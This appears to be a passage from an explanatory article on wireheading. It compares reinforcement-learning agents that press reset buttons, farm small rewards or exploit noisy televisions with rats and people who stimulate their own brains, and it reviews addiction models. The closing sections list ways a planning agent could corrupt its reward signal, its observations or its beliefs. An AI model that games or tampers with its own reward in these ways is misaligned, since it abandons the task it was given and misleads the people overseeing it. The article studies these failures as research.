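Metoyer offered an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses "done" about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps its needs low and probably earns it nearly all of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. The agent can then learn little from its needs except when to press. It also rarely reaches the goal, and in a normalised batch the frequent small rewards from pressing may outweigh the occasional large reward for reaching it.

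The training logs fit this account. The median DoorKey run with the reset first reached the goal after 27,344 of its two million steps, and only one of the 80 runs never reached it. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only seven had partly learned the task before getting worse. The other 70 reached the goal by luck and never learned to repeat it. The role of normalisation remains unclear, because without normalisation, agents with the reset failed, but so did agents that had only the task reward.

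The robot at the shelf comes to repeat the bump, but these agents never settled on any one choice. Another result from the same project is closer to the robot's case. When needs grew quickly and "done" did nothing, some DoorKey agents repeatedly picked up the key and dropped it, because each pickup relieved the need to grasp. Metoyer calls this *farming*. With normalisation, no agent farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

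Farming was also a poor policy judged by the agents' own reward. The other two needs stayed near their maximum, and among farmers trained at a growth rate of 1/20, even the best unsolved episode had a negative return. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but nearly all of them later stopped doing this and solved the puzzle.

Metoyer suspected that agents learn to farm because they discover farming before the goal, just as the robot finds the bump before the block. To test this, Metoyer started 20 agents in the room with the goal early in training and predicted that at most 4 would farm. Ten did, compared with 9 of 20 that started in the usual place. Finding the easy reward first did not explain this habit, though it may still matter for the robot, whose task is far harder to discover by chance.

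### How much the press had to cost

Metoyer then charged the DoorKey agents for each press of "done". These runs used the slower growth rate and normalisation.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) | Episode length late in training (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
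| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

A penalty of 0.1 per press restored the task in every run. The robot at the shelf would need a penalty of 0.87 because its button gives a reward of 1 on every press, whereas an agent that has just reset its needs gains almost nothing by resetting them again. At 0.1 per press, pressing 91 times in an episode would lose the agent 9.1, about twelve times the 0.75 that its needs can provide at most. At 0.01, the agents cut back to about 27 presses per episode, which lost them 0.27 and left most of the 0.75.

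Using a smaller grid and leaving out the need for new views, Metoyer calculated that the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. A penalty of 0.01 is just below that threshold and 0.1 is well above it. Metoyer tested nothing in between, so it is unclear whether PPO recovers just above the threshold or needs a larger penalty, as the robot would if it had never fetched a block. Metoyer had expected 0.1 to be too low and predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the puzzle. At 0.1, 7 of the 20 agents still pressed "done" at least once per episode on average, but they all learned the task.

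The evidence comes from two small grid worlds and one algorithm. Apart from normalisation, Metoyer kept PPO's settings almost unchanged. One of those settings rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, so it could have contributed to the near-random behaviour, but Metoyer did not test other values. The reset was always one action away and in most runs carried no penalty, which may not be true of other systems. After the experiments finished, Metoyer ran the main checks that solving was optimal. These checks cover a sample of layouts and assume an agent that can see the whole grid.

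Metoyer wrote down most predictions before training the agents, and the results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses. Several of those concern farming, and one concerns the price of 0.1. These failures weaken Metoyer's explanations more than the main result, since a difference between 0 out of 20 runs and 20 out of 20 is very unlikely to be chance.

### The noisy television

The closest earlier case is a curious agent, which predicts what it will see next and receives its prediction error as an intrinsic reward. Familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward, so the agent moves on. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) tested this reward in 54 simulated environments. With no other reward, one agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* In a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end, agents trained on that reward alone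 never found it, but agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could never predict the next picture, so changing the channel always produced a prediction error. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough. Burda and colleagues observe that an agent that causes the randomness itself "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

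The channel-changing action is a kind of reward button, and using it is self-stimulation. Prediction error was meant to indicate something the agent could learn, but here the agent produces it without learning anything. The reward signal is still correct, because the prediction is wrong each time.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both artificial curiosity and this problem to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that the original curiosity method failed completely in a grid world where some cells showed random patterns, because its error on those cells stayed high however long it trained.

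One later method is designed to ignore anything the agent can't affect. This should protect the agent from a television that flickers on its own, but not from one it can operate with a remote control, because its actions change the picture.

A television that the agent cannot control may only distract it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested a PPO agent that received a novelty bonus. This agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trained by another method, even after finding the goal. Its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

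Noise that the agent can trigger hurt performance much more in a comparison by Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*. They trained agents on intrinsic reward alone in three MiniGrid puzzles, including a version of KeyCorridor, and counted how often the agents happened to solve them. With the noise, five of the seven methods dropped to almost no successes in all three puzzles. The noise had less effect in a simulated puzzle that involved pressing buttons in the right order, where several methods kept most of their performance.

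The two methods that kept working in MiniGrid train several predictors and reward the agent when the predictions differ, rather than when they are wrong. When the input is pure noise, the predictors gradually settle on the same average guess, so the reward disappears even though every prediction is still wrong. Another approach, which goes back to Schmidhuber, rewards the agent for improving its predictions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a new version of this approach, but still describes reliable exploration near a noisy television as an open problem.

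Older curiosity rewards have no cap like the 0.75 in Metoyer's puzzles. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that some of them keep rewarding the agent for randomness it already understands. For example, a reward for surprise equals, on average, the entropy of the agent's forecast, which measures how uncertain the forecast is. A screen that shows one of two pictures with equal probability gives an average of one bit of reward per look, however many times the agent has seen both. The television could therefore give the agent more reward than the goal does. The slow learning that Burda and colleagues saw might mean that their agents were learning badly, or that they were learning what the combined reward favoured. Metoyer's cap rules out the second explanation for the agents with the reset.

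## What happened when animals and people could stimulate their own brains?

The rat experiments behind the word "wireheading" began by accident. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, set out to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. He implanted an electrode in a rat's brain, let the rat wander around an open enclosure, and pressed a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. Olds and a colleague, Peter Milner, then gave the rats a lever so that they could deliver the current themselves.

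### Fifteen rats and a lever

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported on 15 male rats with electrodes in various parts of the brain. Pressing a lever in the test box sent a weak current through the electrode, and the rats got no other reward for it. For two to four days, each rat spent three hours a day in the box with the current on and half an hour with it off. The experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed the lever at least once. SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, give the results by site.

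| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
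| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The periods without current are the control. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a small region near the midline of the forebrain, nearly stopped pressing the lever when the current was off. The two with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay station for hearing, pressed only when the current was off, so they probably disliked the current. One of the two tegmentum rats responded in 77% of intervals with the current on, and one responded in 81% of intervals with it off. If these were the same rat, the current made no difference to it, and the 77% is not evidence of reward.

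These percentages measure how persistently a rat pressed, so a rat that pressed once every half minute would score 100%, the same as one that pressed every second.

Retellings of Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment tend to blend it with later ones. In a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*, rats press "thousands of times an hour" for current to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger and thirst. The 1954 results list no electrode there. A French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon correctly names the septal area but adds that the rat presses without pause and no longer takes the time to eat. The 1954 experiment could not have shown rats pressing instead of eating, because the box contained no food, and the rats ate normally outside it. Olds and Milner did make strong claims themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes them as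 calling the control that septal stimulation gave them over a rat's behaviour "extreme".

### Faster, longer and through shocks

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews the later experiments in which rats pressed at high rates. Each press of a pedal delivered at most half a second of current, so holding the pedal down did not keep the current on. Without current, a rat pressed about 25 times in its first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. It pressed more at first because the pedal lay under the only opening in the box. With current, the rate depended on which part of the brain was stimulated. It reached 7,000 presses an hour in part of the midbrain and was often around 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus. It was between 400 and 1,100 in the front of the hypothalamus and about 200 at the front of the forebrain.

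Rewarding sites were common. Of 76 electrodes that Olds's team placed roughly at random in the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made rats stimulate themselves and 11 made them avoid the current. The remaining 29 had no effect on motivation.

Olds used a maze with a pedal at the far end to test whether the rats were seeking the current or had fallen into some compulsive movement in a cramped box. On the first day, their first run to the pedal took more than 100 seconds on average. On the next three days, their first runs took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. They made these runs before receiving any current that day, so they were heading for something they remembered.

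In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to earn three more at a lever on the other side. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful foot shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did for food.

Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus stimulated themselves for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, the site that made Olds and Milner famous, were not insatiable in this way. One that pressed about 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times in a whole day when it had access around the clock.

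Even the keenest rats adjusted their behaviour to what the lever did. In a 1956 *Scientific American* article, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces in part, Olds described a rat that pressed about seven more times after the current went off and then fell asleep. Rats also did not always want as much current as they could get, although the evidence here comes from only two animals. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows records from two rats that each had two levers. Both levers delivered stimulation, but one also raised the current a little for next time and the other lowered it. By switching between them, each rat kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours.

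### Food or current

The claim that rats will starve for brain stimulation rests on experiments that made them choose between stimulation and food. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, tested food-deprived rats that could work for either reward and reported that some neglected food and lost weight. In the same year, G. Spies found that hungry rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose stimulation over food, while rats with rewarding electrodes elsewhere did not.

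Two explanations were possible. The current might have switched off the rats' hunger by activating the circuits that normally register a meal, in which case they were not giving anything up. Or the rats might have been as hungry as before and preferred the current.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They implanted electrodes in 22 rats and kept the 16 that pressed at least 50 times in ten minutes. For half an hour a day over four days, a thirsty rat could press one lever for a drop of water or another, on the opposite wall, for a 0.3-second burst of current. It got no other water. After two weeks of free food and water, the same rats chose between current and food pellets under the same rules.

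Eight of the 16 almost completely neglected both water and food. The other eight kept working for both at a steady rate.

Rossi and Stutz had recorded the exact timing of every burst of current each rat gave itself. Later they replayed the bursts into its brain while only the water or food lever worked. If the current had removed thirst or hunger, the rats should have drunk or eaten less during the playback, but they did not. The eight rats that had gone without food or water were therefore still hungry or thirsty when they pressed for current, and they pressed for it because it was the stronger reward.

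Of the eight rats that neglected food and water, seven had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons. None of the rats that kept eating and drinking had an electrode in the bundle, and three of them had septal electrodes. But Rossi and Stutz acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the site from the strength of the reward, because the eight rats that neglected food had also pressed faster for current before the test.

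Rats can starve themselves for stimulation, but the claim is usually made without most of its conditions. The electrode has to be in the right place, and in this experiment food was available only during the same 30 minutes as the current. A rat with food in reach all day could press for hours and still have time to eat. The current also has to be strong enough to compete with food. Rats offered a choice between brain stimulation and sugar pellets have sometimes preferred the sugar or shown no preference, depending on the pulse rate and the amount of sugar.

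### People who could press

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, gave patients with implanted electrodes a small unit with buttons so that they could stimulate their own brains and describe the effect. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he reported on two of these patients and concluded that people will stimulate some parts of the brain very often for reasons other than pleasure.

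One patient, who had narcolepsy, preferred the button connected to the septal area. It felt good, like building up to an orgasm, but the orgasm never came. The patient explained that the sometimes frantic pressing was an attempt to reach it, and found this frustrating. The other patient, who had epilepsy, pressed most often for stimulation of a site in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. This brought the patient to the verge of recalling a memory, and the patient kept pressing in the hope of recalling it, though the stimulation did not feel especially good.

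A later patient of Heath's, known as B-19, pressed the button more than a thousand times in some three-hour sessions, reported intense pleasure and protested when the staff took the stimulator away. Heath was using the stimulation to try to change the patient's sexual orientation. That was an abuse by present standards, and it also weakens the evidence, because the only detailed account comes from people who wanted the treatment to look successful.

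The clearest case of harm is a medical complication that *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reported in a 48-year-old woman. She had an electrode in the right side of her thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and found that the stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive.

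Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. A single case is enough to show that such addiction is possible, but not how often it happens. The patient was also seriously ill before she had the stimulator, so we can't tell from the report how much of her anxiety and inactivity came from using it.

Human patients, unlike rats, could describe how the stimulation felt. Three patients who would not stop pressing the button gave different descriptions. B-19 described pleasure, the woman with the thalamic electrode described arousal alongside a habit she wanted to stop, and the patient with epilepsy described something closer to an itch.

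### What the current acts on

Olds estimated that an electrode fired cells at least half a millimetre from its tip, a range that includes many kinds of cells in a rat's brain. The results still suggested that the current was reaching the circuits for ordinary rewards. At some sites, rats pressed more when they were hungry. At one site in the caudate nucleus, a rat stopped pressing after castration and started again when Olds's team injected it with testosterone. Olds inferred that the brain has one reward system for food, another for sex, and so on.

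Later recordings from single cells support part of this. *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) found that some neurons in monkeys responded both to rewarding current and to the sight or taste of food.

Many of the best sites for self-stimulation lie along the medial forebrain bundle, which carries signals to and from the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Experiments on monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in the 1990s pointed to a different role for dopamine, a chemical messenger long described as the brain's pleasure chemical. When a monkey unexpectedly received a squirt of juice, its dopamine neurons fired in a short burst. Once the monkey had learned that a light always came before the juice, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice followed the light, their firing dropped below its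 usual level when the juice was due.

This pattern closely matches the gap that raised the robot's estimates at the shelf in temporal-difference learning. Neuroscientists call that gap the *reward prediction error*. The error is positive when juice arrives unexpectedly, because the reward is larger than the monkey predicted. It is also positive when a light signals that juice is coming, because the monkey now expects more reward than it did a moment before. The error is about zero when juice arrives on schedule, and negative if expected juice doesn't arrive.

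On this account, a rat that triggers its own dopamine neurons receives a signal that things have just gone better than expected, not the equivalent of juice. The signal strengthens the action just before it, pressing the lever. Ordinary rewards lose this effect as they become predictable, but a burst of dopamine forced by an electrode may keep it. Some computational models of addiction start from this possibility.

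### Working for something without enjoying it

Prediction error explains how a rat learns to press, but not whether the rat enjoys it. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has argued since the late 1980s that the brain handles *liking*, the pleasure of getting a reward, separately from *wanting*, the pull that makes an animal seek the reward and work for it. The two are easy to confuse because they usually go together.

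Berridge measured liking by facial expressions instead of by how hard an animal works. The experimenter puts a liquid directly into a rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to seek anything. The rat licks its lips and sticks out its tongue if the liquid is sweet, and gapes and shakes its head if it is bitter. Human babies make similar faces.

Berridge and colleagues first destroyed nearly all the dopamine supply to parts of the rats' forebrains. These rats no longer wanted to eat and would have starved with food in front of them, but they still licked their lips at sugar, a sign that they liked it.

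Olds had noticed that rats ate when an experimenter switched on certain electrodes in the side of the hypothalamus, and that they pressed for current at these same sites at extremely high rates. If the current felt like the pleasure of food, it should have made food taste better. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this by watching rats' faces during stimulation that made them eat. Although the rats ate more, they showed no more signs of liking sugar than before. If anything, they made more of the faces that go with an unpleasant taste.

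This undermines the usual inference that a rat greatly enjoys whatever it works very hard for. Two of Heath's patients gave more direct evidence against that inference when they said that they were pressing for something they never got. The rat results don't prove that the current itself was unpleasant, though, because facial expressions measure a rat's reaction to a taste, and stimulation could feel good in some way that never shows on its face.

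Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018), in *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, studied two types of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. Mice could activate one type or the other by touching a metal spout or, in a separate task, by going to a particular place. They worked intensely to activate neurons with D1 dopamine receptors, and they sought out the place that activated them. Mice that could activate neurons with D2 receptors also touched the spout to do so, though less often. But they did not seek out the place that gave the same stimulation, and a few gradually came to avoid it. Whether a mouse "wants" D2 stimulation seems to depend on which task is used to test it.

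### Switching on dopamine neurons with light

Cole and colleagues could choose which type of neuron to stimulate because they used *optogenetics*, which activates neurons with light instead of current. A researcher injects a virus that carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein. Only the chosen type of neuron makes the protein, and light from an optical fibre in the brain switches those neurons on. The method can be very selective. In *High-Yield Methods for Accurate Two-Alternative Visual Psychophysics in Head-Fixed Mice* (2017), 95% of the neurons that made the protein also had the chemical marker of a dopamine neuron.

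This method let researchers test whether dopamine neurons alone are enough to support self-stimulation. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that they are. Untrained mice readily learned to press a lever for light on their dopamine neurons, with no natural reward involved. Mice that press for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice did not. When the experimenters changed the number of presses needed for each flash, the mice changed how fast they pressed, as if to keep the flashes coming at a steady rate. This resembles the behavior of the two rats that held their current within a narrow range.

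Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) report in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons potentiates the initiation of conditioned approach behavior* that the mice pressed the lever fast and constantly, but their pressing fell off rapidly once the lever stopped delivering light. Like Olds's rat that went to sleep, these mice were not stuck repeating a movement.

It is less clear what happens when the stimulation still works but also brings pain. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, trained male mice to poke their noses into a hole to receive three seconds of pulsed laser light on the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area. Training took 11 daily one-hour sessions, and by the end a mouse had to poke three times for each dose of light. Then, for three days, every third dose came with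 a half-second shock to the feet.

Half of the 38 mice in the main group kept switching on their dopamine neurons in spite of the shocks, as did 6 of 20 (30%) and 12 of 24 (50%) in two further groups. The rest quickly cut back.

Yang and colleagues found no sign that the persistent mice wanted the light more or felt the shocks less than the other mice. When each dose of light required more pokes than the last, rising from one to as many as 603, both kinds of mice gave up at about the same point. They also reacted equally quickly to a hot plate. The persistent mice had, however, taken more light during training, before there were any shocks. Yang and colleagues suggest that they were already poking more out of habit.

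In the mice that persisted, neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals detect and react to threats, responded less to the shocks. To test whether this caused the persistence, the researchers used a drug to quieten these neurons in the group of 20, and the number of persistent mice rose from 6 to 16. In the group of 24, they made the neurons more active, and the number fell from 12 to 7. Neither change affected how rewarding the light was when there were no shocks.

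The exact shares depend on how the mice were sorted and punished. A computer program sorted them into two clusters by comparing their behaviour under punishment with their behaviour before it, so a mouse counted as "persistent" only relative to the others. The shock was fairly mild, at 0.2 milliamperes, and came with only a third of the doses. A stronger or more frequent shock would probably have stopped more of the mice. But all the mice had the same training and the same access to the light, and they still split into two groups once the shocks began.

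## How alike are the robot and the rat?

A rat that presses a lever for current and a robot that bumps a shelf for reward learn in much the same way. Each has a signal that normally follows something useful, such as food for the rat or a delivered block for the robot, but each can also trigger that signal without getting the food or delivering the block. The signal strengthens whatever behavior came just before it, so the rat presses the lever more often and the robot bumps the shelf more often.

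The same theory covers both the robot and the rat because neuroscientists borrowed it from computer science. In the 1990s Read Montague and colleagues noticed that the dopamine bursts Schultz had recorded in monkeys matched the error in temporal-difference learning, as the neuroscientist A. David Redish recounts in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021). But a false signal can enter the theory's equations at more than one point, and its effect depends on where it enters.

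### A surge that prediction cannot cancel

An ordinary reward stops teaching once the learner fully expects it, because the error falls to zero. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine by chemical means, whatever the brain was expecting. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish worked out what this would do to a temporal-difference learner if dopamine carries the error. Suppose the learner leaves state S_k after a delay d and enters state S_l. Its error is then

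δ = max{γ^d[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] − V(S_k) + D(S_l), D(S_l)}

V is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come from a state, and D is the surge from the drug. The first expression in the braces is the usual gap between outcome and prediction, plus the surge. The second keeps the error from falling below D. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(S_k), as the robot does with its own estimates.

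In an invented example, the reward R is 1, the surge is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5. There is no discounting, and nothing follows the reward, so V(S_l) is 0.

| Time received | Ordinary reward: error | Value afterwards | Drug: error | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3rd | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4th | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
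| 10th | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 1.75 |

On the fourth dose, the first expression is 1 − 1.05 + 0.2 = 0.15. The floor raises this to 0.2, and from then on every dose adds 0.1 to the value. Without the floor, the value would settle at 1.2, and the drug would act like an ordinary reward that was a fifth larger.

In Redish's simulations the surge was only 0.025, against a reward of 1. The reward explains why simulated users took the drug at first, and the surge slowly made the habit harder to break. They chose the drug more often as they gained experience, though they could still choose an alternative if it was large enough. When the cost rose, they cut back on natural rewards nearly twice as steeply as on the drug.

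Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value grows without limit in a brain, because brains have ways to compensate. In a variant of his model where each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, all values stayed finite and the behaviour was similar.

The robot's button acts on R, not on the error, so its estimate for bumping settles at about 5.26 however many times it bumps the shelf. A trainer could therefore make fetching the better policy by raising the reward for it. If a bump takes two steps and a fetch takes ten, a reward of about 8 per block would be enough, although the robot would still have to discover that fetching was better. A value that kept growing would eventually exceed any fixed reward, so Redish expected vouchers, which some clinics give patients for staying off drugs, to work best early in an addiction.

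### Testing the model on rats

Suppose a rat learns that a tone comes before food, and an experimenter then adds a light alongside the tone. The rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. Psychologists call this *blocking*. If the reward is a drug that always produces an error, the rat should learn about the light too, so Redish predicted that blocking would not occur with drugs.

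In the first test, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found in 2007 that cocaine does show blocking, which contradicted the model. Redish also reports a 2010 test of a related prediction by Marks and colleagues. Their rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model even a small dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results did not fit that prediction.

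Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine after its release, whereas nicotine makes dopamine neurons fire in bursts, which is closer to an error signal. (Koulchitsky and colleagues had found in 2012 that cocaine increases bursts too, at least in awake rats.)

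Each of 134 male rats received either food or intravenous nicotine as a reward. For ten days, some rats received a first cue together with the reward, while the others received the cue and the reward at unrelated times. For four more days, all the rats received a second cue with the reward. In the final test, one of two levers switched on the second cue, so a rat that had learned nothing about that cue should have pressed the two levers about equally.

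With food, rats without a useful first cue made 69% of their presses on that lever, compared with 59% for rats with one, so the first cue had blocked learning about the second. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, which suggests no blocking. But 55% is not reliably above chance, so even the nicotine rats without a useful first cue had learned little about the second. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

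The strongest claim rests on the seven nicotine rats that had worked hardest for the first cue. They made 91% of their presses for the first cue and 74% for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. In eight comparable food rats, the share fell significantly, from 92% to 66%. But a test on seven rats can easily miss a real drop, so Redish's description of the result as "exactly as predicted" by the model seems too generous.

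The better evidence for a forced error comes from a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, described in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015). Steinberg's team taught rats that a sound meant sugar, then added a visual cue. While the rats consumed the sugar they expected, the team used light to activate their dopamine neurons. These rats later looked for sugar when they saw the visual cue alone, but rats that had received the same light between trials mostly did not. A burst of dopamine at the right moment can therefore make rats learn from a reward they fully expected, as the surge does in Redish's equation.

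It is less clear what an animal learns from such a dopamine burst. In the model, the burst only makes a state more valuable. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports that bursts can restore blocked learning about neutral cues without making those cues valuable.

The model also predicted that an experienced animal would show a rise in dopamine at the cue and another at the drug. Researchers have since observed both, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. Keiflin and Janak add that cocaine still releases dopamine when a rat fully expects it. But the release comes late and lasts a long time, and in rats whose cocaine use had escalated, the brief dopamine response to the cue had shrunk.

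One revision, *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), adds a reward threshold that rises with long-term use. Redish now treats a runaway error as one of several faults that can lead to addiction, and thinks it probably affects only some users. This narrower claim is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute, because any animal that shows blocking could belong to the unaffected majority.

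### A drug for a snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) started from Redish's model in an early experiment on machines. They used the game of Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid, grows by one square with each seed it eats, and dies if it hits a wall or itself. A seed was worth 20 points. They added a "drug" that was worth k times as much but lengthened the snake by u squares. A long snake is hard to steer, so the drug gives more reward now but makes later reward harder to get.

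Unlike Redish's drug, the one in Behzadan and colleagues' model is only a larger ordinary reward, and the learner's prediction error for it can shrink to zero. They also define addiction differently, counting an agent as addicted if it takes the drug because the immediate reward outweighs the loss from ending up in a worse position. If the agent's estimates are correct, taking the drug gives it the higher discounted return. This resembles the economists' theory of rational addiction, in which users weigh costs and benefits but discount the future. Redish presented the 2004 model as an alternative to that theory.

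Behzadan and colleagues derived two conditions for addiction on an n × n grid, where L_0 is the snake's starting length:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L_0 and k/u < 1

Under the first condition, the drug's extra reward is larger than all the reward the snake could still get by eating seeds until it fills the grid. Under the second, the drug gives less reward than seeds per square of added length. On the 8 × 8 grid, with a starting length of 4 and γ at 0.9, the first condition requires k to be above 55, and the second then requires u to be above 55 too. Only 60 squares are free at the start, so a single dose would nearly fill the grid.

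The experiments were not close to meeting this requirement. One setting used k = 1.5 and u = 4, and another used k = 6 and u = 8. Behzadan and colleagues say the latter meets both conditions, but it is far from meeting the first. Addiction could still occur, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. However, the experiments did not test the formula.

Q-learning agents in a baseline game, where the drug gave no reward or growth, scored significantly higher than agents in either drug setting. Agents in the drug settings ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. A snake that went for the nearer item would eat much the same mix. The drug also made the game harder by making the snake grow faster, which could explain the lower scores. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that their agents got stuck in a mediocre strategy and that more exploration might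 fix this. That sounds more like Metoyer's agents, which failed to learn their task, than like the rats at the lever. Metoyer's 2026 experiments also had a better control, because the puzzle stayed the same when the reset stopped working.

### Where the false signal enters

Other work on wireheading concerns agents that plan. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) start from AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They then suppose that the agent's actions can affect parts of the agent itself, and list what it could corrupt.

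| What the agent corrupts | Example |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | It replaces every future reward with the largest possible number |
| The reward function | It changes the rule so that every state earns the maximum |
| An observation | It feeds itself a picture of gold wherever it goes |
| The observation function | It changes how its sensors work so that every square looks like gold |
| A belief | It edits its memory so that it believes a dirty room is clean |
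| The rule for updating beliefs | It rewrites the rule so that any evidence suggests the room is clean |

An agent has a reason to corrupt only what its reward depends on. It can gain by faking a picture of a room if its reward depends on the picture, but not if its reward depends on the room's actual state.

Majha and colleagues built the first four cases as grid worlds, where stepping on a blue tile corrupted the chosen part. Agents that searched far enough ahead consistently went for the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed it.

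The shelf's press on the button also belongs in the table, under either an observation or the reward signal, depending on what counts as the reward function. Redish's drug doesn't fit in the table, because it leaves the reward unchanged and alters the error that the learner computes from it. Majha and colleagues didn't need a category for this error because a planner like AIXI doesn't compute one, but the table should include it for agents that learn as the robot does.

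Mice that switch on their dopamine neurons with light seem to belong in this missing category. Olds's rats are harder to place. Neurons in the side of the hypothalamus send signals to dopamine neurons. They also respond to rewards, and according to Keiflin and Janak, most of that response does not depend on whether the animal expected the reward. Electric current there might therefore act as extra reward, added before the brain subtracts the reward it predicted. If so, some of Olds's rats resemble the robot more than drug users do.

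### What the rat has and the robot lacks

Evolution shaped the rat's reward system, while a designer chose the robot's. Drugs act on the rat's system because they resemble chemicals that neurons already use, but nothing in the rat's ancestry prepared it for a lever wired to its brain. The rat could reach its reward channel only after surgery, whereas a robot's designer may leave a button within reach by mistake. We therefore can't use the rat experiments to estimate how often machines will be able to reach their reward. A designer can also move the button, which evolution could not do for the rat.

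Rats have limits that a simple learner lacks. A rat gets full when it eats, and Redish notes that even with cocaine, rats often press just enough to keep the drug at a steady level in the body. Nothing in Q-learning makes the thousandth reward worth less than the first. A designer can build something like hunger into the reward, as Metoyer did, but otherwise the robot may be more persistent than most rats.

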